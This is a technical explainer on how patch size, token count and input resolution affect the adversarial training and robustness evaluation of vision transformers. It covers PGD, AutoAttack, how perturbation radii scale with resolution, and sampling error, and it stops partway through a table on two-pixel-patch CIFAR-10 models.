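# Patch size, token count and input resolution in adversarially robust vision transformers

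## Patches, tokens and adversarial training

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into a grid of square patches, turning each patch into a vector called a token, and processing the tokens together with a transformer, the architecture used in language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design.

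As with other image classifiers, an attacker can make a ViT pick the wrong class by changing pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered in this way. How well it works and how much compute it needs depend partly on two early design choices, the patch size and the input resolution. The patch size (P) is the side length of each patch in pixels, and the input resolution (R) is the side length in pixels of the image the network receives after resizing and cropping.

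### One image through a ViT-B/16

The name ViT-B/16 means a Base-size model with P = 16. A colour image with R = 224 has three values per pixel, 150,528 in all. Cutting it into 16-pixel squares gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

The first layer multiplies those 768 numbers by a learned matrix, the same for every patch, to produce the patch's token. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) calls this layer the PatchStem. The token also has 768 entries, but the two numbers match only by coincidence, at P = 16. The model's size sets the token's width, while the number of colour values in a patch grows with the square of P. A ViT-B/32 compresses 3,072 colour values into 768 entries, and a ViT-B/8 expands 192 values into 768.

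The matrix treats all patches alike, so a token contains no information about its patch's position in the image. The network therefore adds a learned vector called the position embedding to each token, with a different vector for each place in the grid. It also puts another learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197 tokens.

These 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers with the same structure, each consisting of attention followed by a small network that processes each token separately. In attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token. For each token, it compares the query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. A Base model does this in 12 parallel heads per layer, and each head computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights. Attention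 is the only place where tokens mix, and it has no built-in dependence on distance, so an altered patch can influence any other token from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already attend to most of the image.

After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token. In a fine-tuned model, one linear layer maps the token's 768 entries to a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

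### Counting tokens

For a square image the token count (N) is the number of patches:

N = (R/P)²

This count excludes the class token. The table applies the formula to settings common in robustness research. Its last column gives the number of colour values in the whole image, which are the values an attacker can change.

| R | P | Grid | N | Colour values per patch | Colour values per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
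| 224 | 32 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| 224 | 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 768 | 150,528 |
| 224 | 14 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 588 | 150,528 |
| 224 | 8 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 192 | 150,528 |
| 84 | 14 | 6 × 6 | 36 | 588 | 21,168 |
| 336 | 14 | 24 × 24 | 576 | 588 | 338,688 |
| 32 | 4 | 8 × 8 | 64 | 48 | 3,072 |
| 32 | 2 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 12 | 3,072 |

The last two rows are for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32×32-pixel images that much of the robustness literature uses because adversarial training on them takes relatively little compute. At P = 16, each image would yield only four tokens, so models for these datasets usually use small patches.

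Once a model is trained, its input resolution R is much easier to change than its patch size P. The shape of the patch-embedding matrix depends on P and the token width, so a new R leaves it intact. Only the position embeddings no longer fit the grid, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate them in two dimensions. A new P changes the shape of the matrix. To use a ViT-B pretrained with 16-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, had to downsample the patch-embedding weights from 16 × 16 to 4 × 4. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) describes the same conversion and names the result ViT-B/4.

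Two exceptions to the formula come up in the robustness literature. First, the formula assumes that patches do not overlap, but *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) uses 4-pixel patches placed every 2 pixels for CIFAR-10. Without padding, this makes a 15 × 15 grid of 225 tokens, while the formula gives 64. The token count therefore depends on the stride as well as the patch size. Second, hierarchical models start from small patches and merge them in stages, so a single N does not describe them. ConvNeXt, a hierarchical convolutional network, cuts a 224-pixel image into 4-pixel patches, which gives 3,136 positions at the start and far fewer at the end.

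### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is), δ a perturbation and S the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner problem is an attack that holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed δ that makes the loss largest. The outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images.

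Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which changing each colour value would increase the loss. The update moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction, and the projection Π brings any value that has left the allowed set back into it. Suppose no value may change by more than 4/255 (four levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale), and the attack takes two steps of 3/255 from the clean image. If a value's gradient keeps its sign, the total change reaches 6/255 and the projection reduces it to 4/255. If the gradient changes sign after the first step, the second step returns the value to where it started.

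Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly and that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They tested only small images, from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The number of attack steps used in training still varies a lot between papers. Mo and colleagues use 10 on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues mostly use 2 on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with a variant of PGD that adapts its own step size. Each step needs one more forward and backward pass through the network, so the extra computation from more tokens is repeated several times per image.

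### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the set of all valid images within a radius ε of the original. Distance is usually measured with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

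Singh and colleagues test ImageNet models at ε = 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, with colour values scaled between 0 and 1. These radii can be compared by calculating how much each allows a 224-pixel image to change.

| Norm | Radius | Change per value if spread evenly | Values it could move across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4/255 | none |
| ℓ2 | 2 | about 1.3/255 | 4 |
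| ℓ1 | 75 | about 0.13/255 | 75 |

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel value slightly but none by much. An ℓ1 attacker can turn a few dozen values from black to white, but then has almost no budget left for the rest. At the radii typically used, none of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbation sets contains another, so training against one gives no guarantee against the other two. A norm used only at test time is an unseen threat model.

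Most ImageNet papers train against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255, and most CIFAR-10 papers use 8/255, but the radius can be much smaller. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a ViT-B/32 image encoder and two PGD steps at 1/255. Its average robust accuracy of 35.61% at that radius does not show how the same model would perform at 4/255, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and radius.

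### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. A ViT-B/16 that Singh and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) has a clean accuracy of 73.3%. Its robust accuracy is 50.0% under ℓ∞, 52.1% under ℓ2 and 33.1% under ℓ1. The model was not trained against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, and protection carried over to them unevenly.

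Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the one tried did not. This used to be a serious problem because researchers chose and tuned their own attacks. Many defences that looked strong had only made the chosen attack fail, for instance by producing gradients too close to zero for PGD to follow.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the tuning away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

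- Auto-PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It starts with a large step, and halves the step and returns to the best point found so far when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, which does not fail when the network's scores are merely scaled up. It aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

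AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the models' original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, and that of the only ImageNet model tested under ℓ∞ at 4/255 fell from 33.4% to 27.6%.

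*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) already described AutoAttack as the de facto standard, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it to score a public leaderboard. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, proposed it only as a minimal test, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Papers that need many evaluations may use an attack that takes less compute. Singh and colleagues do so for some experiments, and put the gap to the full AutoAttack at roughly 1 to 2 points, which is as large as some of the differences between architectures that people care about.

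### More tokens or more pixels

Raising the input resolution R increases the token count as much as lowering the patch size P by the same factor. A ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels has 196 tokens, and either halving P to 8 or doubling R to 448 gives 784. The transformer layers need the same amount of computation in both cases.

With P = 8, a 224-pixel image still has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker can make the same perturbations as before. At 448 pixels there are 602,112 values, and under ℓ∞ the attacker can change each by up to ε. Any perturbation of the small image can be reproduced on the large one within the same ε by copying each pixel's change into a block of four pixels. The attacker can also use finer patterns that cannot be represented on the small image. For this reason, Singh and colleagues describe the ℓ∞ threat model at a fixed radius as more powerful at higher resolution. Under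 ℓ2 and ℓ1, the comparison depends on whether ε grows with the image.

Robust accuracy need not fall as R rises, because a larger input can also contain more detail of the object, which helps the classifier. Only measurement can show which effect is larger.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues enlarge CIFAR images to 384 pixels for fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to get more tokens from a small image when no attacker is involved, but it would also multiply the number of attackable values by 144. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* avoids this by shrinking the patches and keeping the input at 32 pixels, so that the attack radius stays comparable with that of other CIFAR-10 models.

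Someone who sets up an adversarially trained ViT, or checks a claim about one, then has to decide the following, roughly in this order:

1. The norm and radius for the comparison, and what happens to the radius if the models take inputs of different sizes.
2. The patch size, which is hard to change later because the pretrained weights depend on it.
3. The first layer: the PatchStem, or a ConvStem, which replaces the single linear map with several small strided convolutions and yields the same number of tokens.
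4. The test resolution, which one can still change after training.
5. The training resolution, where every additional token adds to the cost of every attack step.
6. How to divide the remaining compute between tokens, attack steps, longer training and a bigger model.

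## Measuring robust accuracy when the resolution changes

If a ViT-B/16 tested at 336 pixels has higher robust accuracy than another tested at 224, the larger input may have helped the classifier. But the attacker may also have had less budget per pixel at 336, the attack may have stopped too early there, or the gap may be noise from a small test set. It also matters whether both attacks changed the image after resizing or one changed it before.

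### The radius under ℓ∞

Under ℓ∞, the same ε is a reasonable choice at any resolution. The limit applies to each colour value separately, so extra pixels do not reduce how far the attacker can move any one of them. Croce and colleagues use this argument for the RobustBench leaderboard on ImageNet, where they set ε = 4/255 for every classifier regardless of input size and treat resolution as a design choice like the architecture. They concede that the attacker's search space is "not fully comparable" between models with different preprocessing.

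At a fixed ℓ∞ radius, a larger image mostly favors the attacker, who has at least as many options. If a model scores higher at 336 pixels than at 224, a weaker threat model cannot be the reason. A lower score at 336 is harder to interpret, since it could come from the attacker's extra freedom or from a worse classifier.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that gradient-based attacks become easier to detect as resolution rises, and argues that CIFAR-10 results therefore generalise poorly to larger images. Detectability does not affect the share of attacked images that a model classifies correctly, but the finding is still a reason not to use CIFAR-10 results to answer questions about ImageNet.

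### The radius under ℓ2 and ℓ1

An ℓ2 limit ε₂ caps the total change to an image, so the attacker has to spread that change over more values when the image grows. Singh and colleagues point out that the average change per value is ε₂/√d for an image with d colour values. Since d grows with the square of the resolution R, this average is inversely proportional to R. If ε₂ stays fixed, a model's robust accuracy can rise at higher resolution just because the attack is weaker.

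They therefore scale the radius with the side of the image, starting from 2 at 224 pixels:

ε₂(R) = 2 · R/224

Copying each pixel's change into a block of four, as before, leads to the same rule. When the side of the image doubles, each squared change occurs four times, so the ℓ2 norm doubles. If the radius also doubles, every allowed perturbation of the small image has an allowed copy on the large one. If the radius stays fixed, the attacker has to halve the strongest perturbations.

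Singh and colleagues warn that the scaled attack is stronger in another sense, because a larger ε₂ lets the attacker change more pixels by the maximum amount. The table shows the calculation for an increase in resolution from 224 to 336 pixels.

| | R = 224, ε₂ = 2 | R = 336, ε₂ = 2 | R = 336, ε₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour values in the image | 150,528 | 338,688 | 338,688 |
| Change per value if spread evenly | 1.31/255 | 0.88/255 | 1.31/255 |
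| Values it could move across the whole range | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Change per value if spent on one 16-pixel patch | 18.4/255 | 18.4/255 | 27.6/255 |

At the fixed radius, the evenly spread attack loses a third of its strength. At the scaled radius it keeps its strength, but an attacker who concentrates on a single patch can now change every value in it by 50% more. The patch covers less of the image at 336 pixels (one of 441 patches instead of one of 196), which partly offsets this increase. The size of the offset is unclear and probably depends on the model.

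No single radius makes the two resolutions equivalent, so it is best to report robust accuracy at both ε₂ = 2 and ε₂ = 3. Every perturbation allowed at ε₂ = 2 is also allowed at ε₂ = 3, so if the 336-pixel model is still more accurate at ε₂ = 3, the fixed radius cannot explain the result. If it is more accurate only at ε₂ = 2, the weaker attack may account for the whole gain.

The same reasoning applies to ℓ1, but the radius has to grow in proportion to the number of values, and therefore to R². The usual radius of 75 at 224 pixels becomes about 169 at 336.

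Whether the perturbation radius is scaled with resolution or kept fixed matters in practice. Singh and colleagues found only marginal ℓ2 gains from higher test resolution once they scaled the radius. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports one ConvNeXt-L with a ConvStem at two test resolutions and keeps the radii fixed at 4/255, 2 and 75.

| Norm | Robust accuracy at 224 | Robust accuracy at 320 | Gain | Fall in the evenly spread budget per value |
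|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 57.7% | 59.4% | 1.7 | none |
| ℓ2 | 47.0% | 56.2% | 9.2 | 30% |
| ℓ1 | 22.2% | 33.8% | 11.6 | 51% |

The gains are largest where the fixed radius weakens the attack most, so much of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 improvement probably comes from the radius. Only a rerun of this model at about ε₂ = 2.9 and ε₁ = 153 would settle this. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores of the paper's own AdvXL models may be inflated for the same reason, because those models finish training at 336 pixels but are tested at the same fixed radii as the 224-pixel models they are compared with.

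### Attacking before or after resizing

An attacker could change either the original photograph or the R × R image produced by resizing and cropping. RobustBench's rule for ImageNet is to measure ε on the preprocessed image, and most published ImageNet results follow it.

The difference can be very large when the resize enlarges the image. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked a ViT-L/16 with 384-pixel inputs that had to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. He measured AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random foreign image as more foreign than a random familiar one. He compared two attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. One changed the enlarged 384-pixel image directly, and the other changed the 32-pixel original, computing the gradient through the resizing step.

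Fort's AUROC fell from 97.98% to 41.33% when he attacked the enlarged image, but only to 93.11% when he attacked the original. With a second scoring method, the drops were 25.27 and 6.98 points. These numbers do not transfer to robust accuracy, because the task was detection and Fort used only 32 attacked images, a simple attack and a model without adversarial training. The gap arises because most of the patterns an attacker can draw on the enlarged image have no counterpart at 32 pixels, and this cause also applies to robust accuracy.

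Most ImageNet photographs are larger than 224 pixels, so the resize shrinks them and the gap under ℓ∞ should be much smaller. If each output value is the average of a block of original values, an attacker who can change every original value by up to ε can shift the average by up to ε, the same shift that an attack after resizing allows. This equivalence is only approximate for real resizing filters, because they overlap. It fails under ℓ2, where the same shift takes a larger norm on the original because more pixels have to change.

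The cleanest way to compare two particular models is to perturb the original photograph and backpropagate through each model's own resizing and cropping. Both models are then tested against the same set of allowed changes to the photograph, and no scaling rule for ε₂ is needed. However, the results cannot be compared with RobustBench scores.

Small differences in preprocessing also matter. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of the software libraries changed the same model's clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, so they kept the versions fixed. In 2022 they also had to correct their leaderboard for image corruptions such as fog and blur, because their code had been resizing and cropping images that were already 224 pixels wide. Removing this step swapped the top two entries.

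### Sampling error

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, too many for a slow attack, so RobustBench uses a fixed random subset of 5,000. For a true robust accuracy p and n images, the standard error of the measured score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a robust accuracy of 55% measured on 5,000 images, the standard error is 0.70 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±1.4 points. The standard error would be 0.22 points with all 50,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000.

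Measuring robust accuracy on a small sample can shift the result by several points. In a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images in RobustBench's documentation, a model scores 52.0% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The same model scores 59.53% on the leaderboard under the full AutoAttack. The full attack includes those two, so it cannot give a higher score on the same images, and the difference must come from the sample. The standard error for 50 images is about 7 points.

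The randomness of the attack has little effect by comparison. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 points for each model.

When two models are tested on different random samples of 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.0 point, so a gap has to exceed roughly 2 points to be distinguishable from noise. Smaller gaps are detectable when both models are tested on the same images, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If q is the share of images on which exactly one model is right and n is the number of images, the standard error is about √(q/n). With q = 10% and n = 5,000, it is 0.45 points, and a gap of 0.9 points is enough.

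Singh and colleagues report gains in ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 0.2 to 2.2 points when they test eight models above their training resolution. The error swallows some of these:

- The gains of 0.2 and 0.8 points do not stand out under either calculation.
- Four gains between 1.1 and 1.3 points stand out only if the two runs disagree on a small enough share of images. For a gain of 1.2 points, the limit is about 19%.
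- The two gains of 2.2 points stand out either way.

Papers rarely report q, although anyone with the per-image results can compute it quickly. All eight gains are positive, which is some evidence that the effect is real, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the models share the same images. Singh and colleagues also picked the best resolution for each model before reporting its gain, which inflates the gains slightly if they used the same images for both steps.

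These calculations treat each trained model as fixed, so they leave out variation between training runs. That variation adds uncertainty to any claim that one resolution is better for training, and it can't be estimated from a single run per setting.

### Attacks that stop too early

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so an attack that stops before it has converged always flatters the model.

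In an extreme example from *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023), a ViT-B trained on discretised adversarial images keeps 64.9% accuracy under FGSM, an attack with one gradient step, but only 26.2% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. An ordinary ViT-B without this training scores 49.4%, 24.7% and 0.0%. The PGD results alone should have raised doubts, because an attack is probably too weak to measure a defended network if an undefended one still classifies about a quarter of the images correctly.

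The gap is smaller for well-trained models but still matters. On the 50 images in the RobustBench demonstration, robust accuracy is 58.0% under plain PGD, 54.0% under the first attack of AutoAttack, and 52.0% after adding the second.

Attack convergence is worth rechecking whenever the token count changes. When a ViT-B/16 goes from 224 to 336 pixels, N rises from 196 to 441 and the attacker has 2.25 times as many pixel values to optimize, but AutoAttack's budgets, including Square Attack's query limit, stay the same. A hand-tuned PGD is more likely to converge poorly, since its step size may no longer suit the radius once ε₂ has grown. If the attack converges less well on the larger input, measured robust accuracy rises with resolution even when true robustness does not. Changing P at a fixed R keeps the number of pixel values the same, but the attack still has to optimize against a different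 network.

The usual way to check whether an attack has overestimated robust accuracy is to double the number of steps, add restarts and see if the accuracy keeps falling. Another warning sign is Square Attack breaking many images that the gradient attacks could not. AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable, and RobustBench's maintainers then ask for an attack designed for that model.

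Studies of resolution are particularly likely to use lighter attacks, because each forward pass takes more compute as R grows. For their resolution curves, Singh and colleagues use only Auto-PGD, with 40 iterations and three target classes instead of nine. In their appendix on resolution, they also cut the test set to 1,000 images. Croce and colleagues used an even shorter version, with 20 iterations, on the CIFAR test sets and got robust accuracies within 0.5 points of the full evaluation on average. Singh and colleagues report a larger gap of 1 to 2 points on ImageNet, so the gap depends on the dataset and the models.

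A constant shortfall would cancel out in the difference between two scores, but the shortfall may vary with R. For ℓ∞, Singh and colleagues reran each model at its best resolution with the full AutoAttack on 5,000 images, and the gains remained. They did not do this for their ℓ2 results at higher resolution, where the standard error is around 1.6 points, so a real gain or loss of a point or two could go undetected.

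Wang and colleagues split their evaluation in a similar way, using 20-step PGD to choose between training recipes and AutoAttack to compare with other papers. Their PGD figures are not directly comparable with AutoAttack figures from a leaderboard.

### Checklist

1. Write down R, P and N for each model, along with its resize and crop settings.
2. Under ℓ∞, use the same ε for both models.
3. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1, report the fixed radius and the scaled one (ε₂ in proportion to R, ε₁ to R²).
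4. Check that both evaluations perturb the image at the same stage, before or after resizing.
5. Use the same images for both models, at least 5,000 of them, and compute the error of the difference from the images on which they disagree.
6. Choose the test resolution on images that do not count towards the final score.
7. Run the full AutoAttack at every resolution in the final comparison, then check that more steps do not lower the scores further.

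## Choosing the patch size

The patch size P cannot be varied in isolation. At a fixed input resolution R, changing P also changes the token count N, and shrinking the image with the patch to keep N constant leaves the attacker fewer colour values to change. The cleanest practical test is to fix R, train the same model at several patch sizes with the same recipe, and measure the joint effect of P and N. On ImageNet, this could be a ViT-B at P = 32, 16 and 8, and on CIFAR-10, a ViT-B at P = 8, 4 and 2.

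We know of no published sweep of this kind for adversarially trained models, though one may exist. The available evidence is one fairly clean comparison between two patch sizes, on an unusual task, and many results in which P changes along with other things.

### CLIP encoders with 32- and 16-pixel patches

The clean comparison comes from Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They took two CLIP image encoders, a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/16, with the same pretraining dataset and a similar number of parameters. They then fine-tuned both on ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255, using two methods:

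- TeCoA trains the encoder to match an attacked image with a text that names its class.
- FARE uses no labels. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same output vector that the original encoder gives the clean image.

In the similarity test, the encoder is given a reference image and two others, and has to pick the one that people consider closer to the reference. The attacker perturbs the reference image within a radius of 4/255 under ℓ∞ or 3 under ℓ2, which is the unseen threat model. NIGHTS is a test set of high-resolution synthetic images, and BAPPS contains small, distorted pieces of real photographs. All scores are percentages.

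| Fine-tuning | P | NIGHTS clean | NIGHTS ℓ∞ | NIGHTS ℓ2 | BAPPS clean | BAPPS ℓ∞ | BAPPS ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 32 | 91.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| FARE | 16 | 90.6 | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.1 | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| TeCoA | 32 | 91.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA | 16 | 91.9 | 79.4 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 27.8 | 19.6 |

Under ℓ∞, the scores for the two patch sizes differ by at most 1.4 points. Under ℓ2, the ViT-B/32 is ahead in all four comparisons, by 2.6 to 7.8 points. The BAPPS scores under attack come from 6,000 examples, so their standard error is around half a point, and the ℓ2 gaps in those scores are far too large to be sampling noise.

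This is the best evidence available on P, but it has limits. The BAPPS result reversed when the same encoders were fine-tuned further on NIGHTS, this time non-adversarially. The ViT-B/16 then led on BAPPS under both norms, by 1.0 to 6.8 points, while the ViT-B/32 kept a lead of 1.0 to 2.5 points on NIGHTS under ℓ2.

Pretraining also matters about as much as P does. A ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO, a method that uses images without text, scores 73.2% under ℓ2 on NIGHTS after FARE fine-tuning, while the CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 65.5% and the CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 70.6%. The gap between the two pretraining methods at P = 16 is 7.7 points, larger than the 5.1-point gap between the two CLIP patch sizes.

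The paper's ViT-L/14 is a poor third data point for patch size because it is much larger than the other encoders and started from a different CLIP release. Its FARE version scores only 52.2% under ℓ2 on NIGHTS, which seems to continue the trend towards worse ℓ2 robustness at smaller P, but either difference could explain the score.

Judging similarity is also much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, and a pattern on one task may not hold on the other. The paper's appendix lists the classification accuracy of the robust CLIP encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. Those figures are worth checking before choosing between P = 32 and P = 16 for a classifier.

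### Other CLIP results

Two 2026 papers on classification with adversarially fine-tuned CLIP point towards smaller patches under ℓ∞, but neither isolates the effect of patch size. Both use a radius of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet radius.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports an average robust accuracy of 33.62% under AutoAttack for a ViT-B/16 trained on 100,000 image-text pairs, and 31.79% for what appears to be its default ViT-B/32 trained on the same number of pairs. These results come from separate experiments that the paper does not compare. Other settings may also differ, so the 1.8-point gap is at most a hint that smaller patches improve robustness.

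*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) compares a ViT-B/32 with a ViT-L, both fine-tuned with FARE. The ViT-L's clean accuracy is 8.04 points higher (67.71% against 59.67%), but the lowest of its three reported robust accuracies is only 2.44 points higher (39.62% against 37.18%). CLIP's usual ViT-L has 14-pixel patches but also several times as many parameters as the ViT-B/32, so this comparison can't separate the effect of patch size from that of model size.

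### ViTs against models that start from 4-pixel patches

On ImageNet, most of the indirect evidence comes from comparing ViTs with hierarchical models. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and ConvNeXt both start from 4-pixel patches. Singh and colleagues report robust accuracy for several models that allow matched comparisons. Within each block of the table below, the models had the same number of training epochs and attack steps. The attack radii are 4/255, 2 and 75.

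| Model | First patch | Epochs / steps | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 16 | 50 / 2 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 33.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 | 50 / 2 | 75.6 | 54.3 | 48.5 | 23.7 |
| | | | | | | |
| ViT-B | 16 | 90 / 3 | 70.4 | 43.0 | 47.3 | 27.1 |
| Swin-B | 4 | 90 / 3 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 44.4 | 18.0 |
| | | | | | | |
| ViT-M | 16 | 50 / 2 | 71.7 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 29.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 4 | 50 / 2 | 74.1 | 52.3 | 43.8 | 19.5 |
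| | | | | | | |
| ViT-S | 16 | 300 / 2 | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 16 | 300 / 2 | 69.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4 | 300 / 2 | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |

The models that start from 4-pixel patches are ahead by 4 to 5 points under ℓ∞ in every block. Among the medium and large models, the ViTs are ahead on the unseen threat models, by about 3 to 5 points under ℓ2 and 9 to 10 under ℓ1. The models in each pair have similar FLOPs, so compute does not explain the pattern.

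The small models in the last block include the Isotropic ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and keeps the same grid throughout, as a ViT does. It has almost the same robust accuracy as the ViT-S under all three norms, and it trails the ConvNeXt-T by 4.4 points under ℓ∞. This suggests that the ℓ∞ gap depends more on the patches and the hierarchy than on whether the model uses attention or convolution.

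However, the ViT's advantage under ℓ2 and ℓ1 disappears at this size. Neither the ViT-S nor the Isotropic ConvNeXt-S beats the ConvNeXt-T by more than 0.3 points under either norm, although both should if 16-pixel patches alone protected against unseen attacks.

Several other differences between these models could also account for the gaps:

- The models use 4-pixel patches only at the start. A ConvNeXt-T has 18 blocks, and 9 of them work on a 14 × 14 grid, the same grid as a ViT with 16-pixel patches. A ViT-B/4 at 224 pixels would process 3,136 tokens in every layer, and no model in the table resembles it.
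- Unlike a ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt mix only nearby positions at first and widen their view in stages.
- The type of first layer matters. When Singh and colleagues gave both Base models a ConvStem, which leaves the token count unchanged, the ℓ∞ gap between them shrank from 4.3 to 1.8 points.
- Small architectural details can change ℓ2 robustness by several points, as the experiments below illustrate.
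- The models start adversarial training from different pretrained weights.

A single architectural detail can have a large effect on robustness. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) converted a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T step by step and adversarially trained each intermediate version against ℓ∞ for 16 epochs. The last step added Layer Scale, a learned multiplier on each block's output. It raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 36.5% to 37.9% but lowered ℓ2 robust accuracy from 36.7% to 29.5%, though both versions start from 4-pixel patches. The 7.2-point drop is larger than any ℓ2 gap between a ViT and its hierarchical counterpart in the table above, and it is well outside the error even though the test used only 1,000 images.

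Replacing the overlapping convolution at the start of the ResNet-50 with non-overlapping patches raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4% but barely changed ℓ∞ robust accuracy, which went from 28.1% to 27.4%. This experiment compares having patches with not having them, so it doesn't show whether P should be 4 or 16, although it is sometimes read as a result about patch size.

The training recipe has a similar effect. Three research groups adversarially trained a ViT-S with 16-pixel patches, and Singh and colleagues tested all three models with the same attack:

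| Epochs / attack steps | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 1 | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| 90 / 3 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| 300 / 2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |

All three rows have the same architecture and P, yet ℓ2 robust accuracy varies by 9 points and ℓ1 by 11. Comparing a ViT from one paper with a Swin from another therefore gives almost no evidence about P. Matched pairs are better, but they only support claims about whole architectures. At Base size, hierarchical models do better on the ℓ∞ attack they trained against, and plain ViTs do better on unseen attacks.

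### Two-pixel patches on CIFAR-10

The highest robust accuracies reported for ViTs on CIFAR-10 come from models with P = 2. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares ViTs with WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that had led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. After 2,000 epochs, WRN-70-16 reaches 70.69% under AutoAttack (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255), and ViT-B/2 reaches 71.31% with about a third as many parameters. A ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs reaches about 75% (the abstract gives 74.97%, the results table 74.94%).

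The paper never varies P, so it cannot show whether two-pixel patches helped. Its other experiments show how much the remaining choices matter:

| Change in Wu and colleagues' setup | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
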